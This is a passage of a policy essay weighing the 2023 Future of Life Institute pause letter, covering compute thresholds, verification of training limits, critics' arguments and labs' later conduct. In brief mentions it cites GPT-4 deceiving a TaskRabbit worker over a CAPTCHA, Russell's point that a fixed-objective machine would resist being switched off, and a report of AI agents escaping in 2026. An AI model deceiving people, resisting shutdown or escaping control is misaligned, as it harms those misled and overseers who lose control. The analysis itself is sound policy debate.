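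Better training methods explain much of this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with one eighth of the compute, so a limit set two years earlier would be eight times too loose. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and needed about a sixth of the compute, almost exactly the reduction expected from an eight-month halving time, though a single pair of models is weak evidence.

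The estimate itself is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of roughly 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference over two years:

| Compute needed halves every | A fixed limit is too loose after six months by a factor of | After two years | Limit equivalent to 2 × 10²⁵ after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.3 | 28 | 7 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 1.7 | 8 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 months | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

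*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also casts doubt on a single rate of progress. It attributes most of the gains to the switch from an older network design to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so progress for small models was much slower. If this is right, a very low ceiling on compute would lose its effect more slowly than the eight-month figure implies. The switch also happened only once, so the past average may be a poor guide to future progress.

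Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, as OpenAI did with o1. A limit on training compute does not cover that computation, though it does cover the extra reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use the time well, if it applies to all of training and not just the first phase.

Altman was right that the letter lacked a definition, but this was manageable for a six-month pause. At the eight-month rate, the limit would have been only 1.7 times too loose by the end, and regulators could have set it a little lower to compensate. OpenAI could have told them the true figure for GPT-4 in confidence. The problem becomes serious if a pause lasts for years and nobody adjusts the limit.

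### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers soon adopted compute as a measure, though for milder purposes than FLI's.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about its training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft | These duties began to apply in August 2025 |
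| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

None of these rules makes a developer stop training when a model reaches the threshold. The AI Act comes closest to the letter's idea, because a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. But the notification leads to supervision, and the developer can keep training in the meantime.

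A threshold does not need to be very accurate if crossing it only brings extra duties. The developer of a harmless model just above the line has to do some extra testing and paperwork. If crossing the line meant a ban, the threshold would block a useful product, and developers would have a much stronger reason to find ways of staying just below it. The success of compute thresholds in law is therefore only partial evidence that a threshold could have supported a pause.

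The European and Californian laws allow for better methods. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users. It could use this power on a model like DeepSeek-V3, which the formula puts at about a third of the EU threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose such a risk. California's law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. FLI's letter has no such provisions, although they were less necessary for a six-month pause.

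### Checking whether anyone is training

The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. The size of the computers needed to train large models makes verification easier. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, assuming it runs at roughly 40% of its maximum speed. At that rate, training a model with GPT-4's estimated compute would take one chip about 1,600 years, or 10,000 chips about two months. A building with 10,000 of these chips uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide.

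Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. The letter allowed companies to go on selling existing systems, and a data centre that is training a new model may look much like one that is answering questions for millions of users, so an inspector would need evidence from inside to tell them apart.

Just before the letter came out, Yonadav Shavit (2023) described a way to get that evidence in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. The scheme has three parts:

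1. Chips occasionally save a record of the network weights they are working on.
2. Developers keep enough information about each training run, including the data, for an inspector to repeat pieces of it and check that they produce the recorded weights.
3. Authorities track the supply of chips, so that developers cannot build up a secret stock.

Inspectors could check compliance by examining a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million declared chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. An inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But undeclared chips never enter the sample, so the method depends on how complete the register of chips is. Very few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, which makes it easier to keep track of them.

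In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance, so that if one failed, the others could still work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that countries could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. They also warned that people could use the same tools to abuse or concentrate power.

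In March 2023 nobody could have verified a worldwide pause well enough to satisfy governments that distrusted each other. A pause among a few American companies would have been easier to verify. Many employees at each company would have known about a large training run, and some of them would probably have reported a broken promise. Regulators could also have asked cloud providers for records.

The technical tools were still unfinished in 2026. Fortune reported that in July, staff from several leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "pace" development. Their statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point. In September, an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear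 arms treaties. One reason to agree is that the chips an AI treaty would restrict have many ordinary uses, unlike missiles, which have few uses besides war.

If the China argument rules out a pause, it also seriously weakens the case for Hinton's preferred rule. He thought the most important regulation was to stop companies from publishing the weights of large models, because bad actors could retrain those models for harmful purposes. He compared publishing weights to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. But a ban in one country does not bind developers in another, and anyone can download what they publish. DeepSeek released V3's weights worldwide, and no inspector can collect all the copies.

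### A delay followed by a jump

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind refused to sign partly because he thought a pause could make things worse. If AI development stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, he argued, a talented programmer at home might end up with as much computing power as a data centre once had. The world would then have to deal with unpredictable newcomers instead of a few leading laboratories whose heads all knew one another.

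The size of the jump depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At the eight-month rate, six months of better methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated that the compute behind the largest models was growing at least fourfold a year, or twofold in six months. If developers caught up on both, their next models would use the equivalent of about 3.4 times as much compute. For comparison, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations under the formula, and GPT-4 used more than 60 times as much.

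A six-month pause would therefore have produced a much smaller jump than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. After ten years, better methods would give a factor of about 33,000 if the same trend continued, before counting better chips. This is a strong objection to a long pause that ends on a fixed date. It is less convincing if the pause also slows the discovery of better methods, which is likely because developers learn a lot from training large models. The objection also assumes that nobody would use the ten years to make the next systems safer.

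Ng thought a six-month pause was too short to matter, because he expected AGI to take perhaps 30 to 50 years. LeCun said it was too early to discuss making such systems safe, because nobody can design seatbelts for a car that does not exist. Both arguments assume that AGI is far away. That assumption has become much harder to defend since 2023, because AI has rapidly improved at carrying out long tasks.

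Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also considered six months too short, but for the opposite reason. He wrote in TIME on the day the letter became public that it asked for too little, though he respected the signatories and thought their moratorium would be better than none. He believed that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He also thought that solving the safety problem could easily take 30 years and that people would not get a second try.

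Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down large computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold and cap training compute, lowering the cap as training methods improved. This answers Hassabis's objection, because the halt has no end date and the falling cap offsets progress in methods.

However, the ceiling becomes harder to enforce as it falls. If it started at GPT-4's estimated compute and halved every eight months, it would reach about 6 × 10²⁰ operations after ten years, which a single H100 can perform in 18 days. The authorities would at first need to watch only a few enormous buildings, but they would eventually have to monitor anyone who owned a single chip.

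Yudkowsky was unusually frank about the force this might require. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, participating countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he clarified that the threat of nuclear retaliation should not deter a conventional attack, and that he was not proposing a nuclear first strike.

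Yudkowsky also conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for enforcing limits by force. This answers the China argument directly, since it does not require every country to agree. But it requires a coalition of nuclear powers convinced enough of the danger to risk a war, and he did not expect such a coalition to form.

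Scher and colleagues at MIRI later worked out a more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Because better methods could make dangerous AI possible below any such limit, the agreement would also prohibit research that makes such AI easier to build. Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. The plan would restrict research far more than the pause letter, which LeCun had already called a new wave of obscurantism.

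## The objections that the letter named the wrong harms and fed hype

Some of the letter's harshest critics thought the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had misdescribed the danger, and that its description would do damage even if every laboratory ignored the request. They cared little whether anyone could enforce a pause. Several were researchers whose work FLI had cited.

FLI opened the letter by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, citing twelve works in a footnote. The first alphabetically is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the biases and environmental costs of LLMs. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded on 31 March 2023 with *Statement from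 the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said that citing people meant claiming only that they endorsed that one sentence, not the whole letter. Even by this test, the citation was poor. Bender wrote on Twitter, as VentureBeat reported, that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom FLI also cited, had argued that existing AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to make those risks worse. Both papers support the claim that AI poses serious risks, but not that the risks come from human-competitive intelligence. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI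 Safety, whom the letter also cited, stood by it.

### Present harms and future ones

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) named three harms that were already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking vast amounts of data to make products that enriched a few firms. Synthetic media were reproducing oppression and making people's sources of information less reliable. Power was becoming concentrated among a few people, which made inequality worse.

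Gebru and colleagues complained that FLI had not addressed synthetic media, labour or bias. Their complaint about synthetic media is too harsh, because FLI had warned of "propaganda and untruth" and asked for watermarks, which they supported and had themselves proposed in 2021. But they were right about labour and bias. The letter does not mention the people who filter violent text for chatbots, the artists whose pictures train image generators, or discrimination by automated systems.

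Much of what Gebru and colleagues wanted instead resembles Russell's own proposals. Companies would have to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and people would always be able to tell when they were looking at synthetic media. The companies that build and deploy the tools would be responsible for making them safe. The two sides differed more over who should decide. FLI did not want to leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues agreed, but they also did not want to leave them to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley. They wanted to give a say to the people AI already affected most, such as migrants facing automated border surveillance, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots.

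Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main problems, but they thought that in each case FLI had chosen a speculative danger over a harm people could already observe.

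| Problem | Danger in the letter | Harm that Kapoor and Narayanan put first | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flood the public with propaganda | People trust chatbots that produce plausible but false statements | The news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles that it had drafted with an automated tool |
| Work | Machines take all the jobs | Companies use artists' work without paying and gain power over workers | Workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
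| Safety | Nonhuman minds replace people | Attackers take over chatbots that are connected to other software | Users had already extracted confidential details about nearly every chatbot on the market |

Kapoor and Narayanan's point about propaganda also weakens an example Russell gave some weeks later, of a system that writes a million tailored articles in a morning. They had argued that disinformation is harder to distribute than to write. LLMs good enough to write it had been freely available for some time, but Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no prominent campaign that used them.

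They also argued that a pause would do nothing about the harm from models already in use. They preferred to regulate each application under product safety and consumer protection law, because a search engine and a medical assistant can hurt people in different ways. To help artists, they suggested taxing AI companies and spending the money on the arts.

A pause may be worthwhile even if it does nothing for underpaid workers, so the critics also needed to show that asking for one did harm. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that science-fiction worries had taken attention and resources away from real risks. Sarah Myers West agreed in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, saying that the letter distracted from regulation and enforcement "in the here and now". In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said that people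 had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

The Future of Life Institute replied that the two sets of concerns were "not mutually exclusive". It said it was concerned about discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to workers, weapons and environmental damage, among other harms. It also pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. In October 2023 it published a letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice that asked for laws on both present and future harms.

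FLI showed that one organisation can care about both present harms and extinction risk, but the critics mainly worried that the two would compete for attention. A legislative committee with ten hours for AI has less time to discuss data workers if it also discusses human extinction, even if every member considers both important.

### Russell's examples of present harm

Russell also talked about present harms. He told the World Economic Forum about a user who had asked ChatGPT for documented cases of sexual harassment at universities. The chatbot invented an incident, blamed a real person for it and cited newspaper articles that did not exist. He complained that chatbots made racist remarks and gave the public medical advice without a licence. Some companies advised users to avoid prompts that led to offensive answers, which he called blaming the victim. He wanted to start with a law against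 machines impersonating people, which would also ban fake influencers who befriend customers to sell them things.

In Russell's view, these harms had the same cause as the loss of control he feared. Developers trained LLMs to produce plausible text, but people wanted beneficial text. An invented citation is plausible because real articles are full of citations. A mistaken objective that produces a false accusation today could do far more damage in a more capable system. If he was right, research on giving machines better objectives would help with both problems.

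An AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would still leave some of the harms on the critics' list in place. It would do nothing for a worker paid $2 an hour, and it might give the owner even more power. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. The assistance game, Russell's model of a machine that learns what a person wants, does little to address those risks. Its basic form has one human and one robot, so it leaves open whose preferences should count when a company owns the robot and other people have to live with the results.

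### An experiment on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the critics' claim in three online survey experiments in 2024. The experiments surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

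The researchers split the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing certain outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

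The table shows how reading headlines about existential risks changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
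| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only the impact rating in Study 2 did, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. The Study 3 figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any loss of concern was probably very small. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

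This is good evidence that alarming headlines do not make the public stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about funding or legislation. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how much money, news coverage or parliamentary time went to each problem. Participants also read the headlines only once, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, when even the control group had probably seen many similar ones.

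Politicians did spend some time on extinction risk in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", notes that the subject had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. But to show that this distracted them, critics would need evidence that officials would otherwise have spent the time on bias or working conditions, rather than on something unrelated to AI.

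Some of the hostility between the two sides came more from identity than from evidence. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction to the letter as a sign of a growing conflict between people concerned about existing harms and people concerned about future ones. But AlgorithmWatch, a group that works mainly on present harms, accepted in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks are serious, while rejecting AGI as the only focus.

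### The charge of longtermism

Gebru and colleagues attributed FLI's priorities to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI is doing today. They associated FLI with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" colonising space and creating trillions of digital people. Information Age's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause* and Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* repeated the charge. The latter also reported that critics traced longtermism's roots to eugenics. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) objected that a wealthy technology elite with such ideas had too much influence over the debate.

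FLI had weakened its case with a footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects". Gebru and colleagues pointed out that eugenics has done real harm since the 19th century.

Longtermism may explain why some of FLI's supporters chose this cause, but the case for worrying about extinction does not depend on it. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Critics who accept that probability have to take the risk seriously whatever they think of longtermism. They could reasonably ignore it if they put the chance at one in a billion, which would mean eight expected deaths. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the probability, which depends on what AI systems can do.

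### "Human-competitive" systems and "digital minds"

FLI wrote that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and that laboratories were racing to build ever more powerful "digital minds". For the first claim, it cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and the "Sparks" paper from Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

Kapoor and Narayanan accused FLI of taking OpenAI's claims at face value. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises and so helps to sell it. They thought that tests designed for humans, such as the exams on which GPT-4 had impressed many people, revealed little about how useful an LLM would be in practice. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that a lawyer needs to do, but we can't assume the same about a program.

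Gebru and colleagues objected to the word "minds" because they thought such language makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text and trust it too readily. They also thought it encourages people to hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. Russell nearly made this mistake when he told the World Economic Forum that an AI system giving unlicensed medical advice should face penalties, but he corrected himself: "Well, not it, but the deployer of the system."

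He was less careful elsewhere in the interview. He said that developers had added "hundreds of millions or billions of human-sized intellects to the world" within a week or two, but also that LLMs were not AGI and often made things up. He explained that the systems might have an impact comparable to that of human minds while being very different from them. A listener could easily have remembered only the first claim.

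The CAPTCHA episode is a clearer case of criti-hype. Both FLI and Russell used the story of GPT-4 tricking a TaskRabbit worker, though FLI at least wrote that GPT-4 "could be prompted" into doing it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's account leaves out most of the help researchers gave the model. The article suggested that a company might exaggerate how scary its product is because this is excellent free advertising. Whatever OpenAI intended, people who wanted to restrain it spread a flattering version of what its model could do.

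FLI answered the charge of hype by saying that AI systems were already human-competitive at a wide variety of tasks and that many leading scientists considered AGI achievable. It conceded that it might be wrong. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of LLMs, supported the letter without believing much of this. He wrote on Twitter that he still thought LLMs were "shallow, and not close to AGI", but that they could do real damage.

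### Which claims have held up

By 2026, AI had become human-competitive at much work done on a computer, including programming tasks that take a person many hours. FLI was right about the direction of AI progress, unlike critics who expected LLMs to remain unreliable text generators.

Bender (2026) still disagrees, arguing that AI is a collection of separate systems built for particular purposes and that the appearance of one flexible learner is an illusion. This describes specialised programs for playing chess or predicting the shape of proteins quite well, but not LLMs, since GPT-4 alone could already answer law questions, write programs and translate. In earlier testimony to the US Congress, Bender warned that people who misjudge these systems can end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios". That was a fair warning about the CAPTCHA story, but it is no longer a good description of losing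 control, because OpenAI's agents did escape in August 2026, although this was a long way from losing control of civilisation.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a better record on how AI would develop. They wrote in March 2023 that making models bigger was no longer the main source of progress, and that new abilities and dangers would come from connecting LLMs to each other and to other software. Developers have since gained a great deal from new training methods and from agents that use tools. Russell expected something similar. By 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan were describing AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They added that this view did not understate AI's impact, so more capable systems alone do not refute it.

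FLI's forecast could come true even if FLI lacked good evidence for it. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, and OpenAI had kept most details of the model secret. Outside researchers had hardly had time to test it, so company papers were nearly the only evidence available. This shortage of evidence is an excuse for citing those papers, but also a reason to word the claim more cautiously.

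The public evidence supported the claims that LLMs were improving quickly and that nobody knew where the improvement would stop. But GPT-4's exam results ranged from excellent to very poor, so the evidence did not justify describing it as close to human level at tasks in general. The phrase "digital minds" had the least support, and FLI did not need it, because Russell's argument about control requires only a system that is good at finding ways to achieve an objective, whether or not it has a mind.

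### Alarm as advertising

Critics still say that warnings about AI help sell it. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with American cigarette makers. When tobacco executives faced evidence against their product in 1953, they kept asking for more research. He argued that AI companies hold off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future dangers.

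The objection about hype fits some company statements better than it fits the letter. A warning costs a company little and may impress investors, but a six-month halt to training would have cost the leading laboratories a great deal. The name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on an early list of signatories only because somebody had forged it.

Another weakness of the advertising theory is that almost anything a company does can seem to confirm it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that if companies promise that AI will transform people's lives, users who have seen little benefit wonder why there is so much excitement, and if they warn that it could become far more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, a writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed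 this as an attempt to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. A better test is whether a company accepts a disadvantage it could have avoided.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought critics were too interested in messaging. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted, he said the most accurate criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. That may be true, but it does not address the complaint that fear is good publicity.

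### Rules that help the largest companies

Narayanan suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. Companies can achieve this by making officials depend on their expertise or by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Suppose every developer has to pay $2 million a year for safety audits. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, but 40% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. The large company might welcome the audits even if they did nothing for safety.

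Kapoor and Narayanan were also worried about secrecy. If the main danger is that criminals will misuse powerful models, companies have a strong reason to keep their models closed. OpenAI had given this as one reason for publishing so little about GPT-4. Closed models would make it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws in systems that millions of people use.

The pause would have spared small developers, because very few organisations could train anything stronger than GPT-4. The risk of capture came more from the rules FLI wanted afterwards. Its policy brief recommended certification for general-purpose models of any size, which could have been expensive for small companies. But the critics' proposals have a similar problem, because documenting training data and accepting liability also cost money. Regulators can reduce the burden by exempting small developers from some duties,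 unless their products are especially dangerous.

People who opposed the pause letter had interests as well. In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for IT, published a letter with more than 1,370 signatures that described AI as a force for good and not an existential threat. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, reported that the BCS chief executive wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI. A professional body would probably gain members and influence from a licensing requirement.

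### What Musk and Mostaque stood to gain

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis wrote that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI, the market leader, and would give other companies, including many that employed signatories, time to catch up. He could be right even if Narayanan was also right about regulation, because a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 holds back the company that already has GPT-4, while expensive permanent rules protect large companies from newcomers.

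Elon Musk is the obvious example of a signatory who might have benefited. He co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later criticised it for taking Microsoft's money (Fortune, 2023). According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, a Nevada filing dated 9 March 2023 registered a company called X.AI with Musk as its only director. FLI dated its letter 13 days later and published it a week after that. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* added that he had reportedly bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter.

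The order of events came up again in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* states that he signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI, but judging by the Nevada filing, the company came first. OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed his plans, and he answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter". This is a poor answer, because readers had good reason to want to know about a rival company even if the letter was not binding. OpenAI had an interest in raising the subject because it was arguing that Musk's lawsuit was meant to help xAI, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*.

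A six-month pause would have had almost no effect on Musk's new company, which had no model on the market and could have spent the time building one as strong as GPT-4 without breaking the terms. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that Musk's foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year. Reuters corrected an early version of its story to describe the foundation as a major donor, not the primary one. Tegmark found it "quite hilarious" that people thought the campaign was meant to slow Musk's competitors, and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

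Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, also signed. His company was best known for its image generator, and FLI's request would have left him free to keep selling and improving image generators, so he too could sign without giving up much. That gives him a possible motive, but there is much less evidence of a direct conflict of interest for him than for Musk.

### Whether a motive matters

A signatory's motive matters when readers treat the signature as evidence. Suppose someone with a rival company would have a 90% chance of signing if they believed stronger models were dangerous and an 80% chance if they did not. Their signature should barely change anyone's estimate of what they believe. If a researcher with nothing to gain would have a 30% chance of signing if they believed the models were dangerous and a 3% chance if they did not, their signature raises the odds that they are sincerely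 worried tenfold. Musk's name brought the letter attention, but it was weak evidence that the danger was real.

Motives matter much less when readers can check an argument themselves. Russell's claim that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off is equally sound or unsound whoever makes it. Russell had a stake of his own, since the letter asked for public funding of technical safety research, his field. Margaret Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, whose business depends on developers sharing models freely. Neither fact establishes whether Russell was right about control or Mitchell about present harms.

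A policy's effects don't depend on the motives of the people who propose it. Sincere people can propose a rule that helps large companies, so Narayanan's suspicion about who would benefit deserved an answer even if every signatory was honest.

### Doom and containment

Yann LeCun had described Russell and others who warned about AI as prophets of doom. Russell replied on the World Economic Forum's podcast: "We're not predicting doom. We're saying we need to work on containment." He said AI would be safe and beneficial if developers did this work properly, but not if they did it badly.

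He compared the dispute with the one over nuclear power, in which supporters and opponents had formed tribes. Nuclear engineers had at least taken safety seriously, partly because everybody knew what a nuclear bomb could do. In his view, most AI developers did not think about safety at all and treated anyone who mentioned risks as an enemy of technology. He said he was proud of the "Luddite of the Year" award that a lobbying organisation had once given him, together with Musk and Stephen Hawking.

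His reply counters the charge that he thought disaster was inevitable, but it is a weaker answer to Kapoor and Narayanan, who had criticised FLI for a "containment mindset". By containment they meant stopping a technology from spreading, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. Russell was thinking of the containment around a reactor, which keeps a dangerous process under control while people use it. Stopping the spread of LLMs is harder than stopping the spread of bombs, because LLMs are much cheaper to build and the knowledge is widespread. A compressed model based on Meta's LLaMA, roughly in the same class as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop.

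Nobody could withdraw the laptop model, but it was too weak to cause the loss of control that Russell feared. The two problems will occur together once models that are hard to control become cheap enough to run anywhere. The spread of cheap models is therefore a good reason to start early on the research Russell wanted, though it also casts doubt on how much time a pause at a few large laboratories could provide for that research.

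## What followed, and how the demand was restated up to 2026

No major laboratory agreed to the pause. OpenAI came closest to doing what the signatories wanted, but not because they had asked. An early version of the letter claimed that the company was training GPT-5, and Altman corrected this at MIT in April 2023, saying, "We are not and won't for some time." Russell called it "up for debate" whether a pause had happened.

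OpenAI would probably have done the same without the letter. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, so half a year without a successor in training was ordinary for the company. By November 2023 Altman was telling the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

Other developers openly continued their work. About a week after the letter was published, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was raising money for a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Google was still training a new model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, publicly announced his company xAI in July.

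### What developers trained during the six months

The table compares the best-known new models with GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on the broad multiple-choice test in the last column. The compute figures for PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Falcon are six operations times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Google did not publish those numbers for PaLM 2, so that row uses figures from the press. Epoch AI estimated the Gemini figure.

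| Model | Developer | Status at the end of September 2023 | Training compute compared with GPT-4 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Google | Released in May | About 0.4 | 78% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Released in July | Not published | 79% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | Released in July | 0.04 | 69% |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Released in September | 0.2 | 70% |
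| Gemini Ultra | Google | Unreleased; Google announced it in December | About 2.5 | 84% or 90%, depending on the method |

None of the models released in those six months was stronger than GPT-4 on this test. But releases alone don't show whether the industry paused, because the signatories had asked for a halt to training. Google almost certainly trained Gemini Ultra during the period, since the model was ready to announce in early December. Gemini Ultra clearly used more compute than GPT-4. Its test results are less clear, because it beat GPT-4 when each model could sample 32 answers but scored lower under the usual method.

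AI labs did not pause in the sense the letter meant. No model stronger than GPT-4 had been released by September 2023, but that reflects how long it takes to train and test one. It also shows why FLI wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, since nobody outside Google could have said then how strong Gemini would be.

### How much the letter changed

Tegmark nevertheless considered the letter a success. He told The Guardian that September that its impact was greater than he had expected, citing the US Senate's hearings with technology executives and the AI safety summit the British government was planning for November. He thought many people had been afraid of looking like "scare-mongering luddites" and that the letter had made it socially acceptable to express alarm.

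The most direct evidence of the letter's influence is a response published on 17 April 2023 by twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. They named the letter as their reason for writing. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed much more political attention, and they asked the presidents of the United States and the European Commission to call a global summit.

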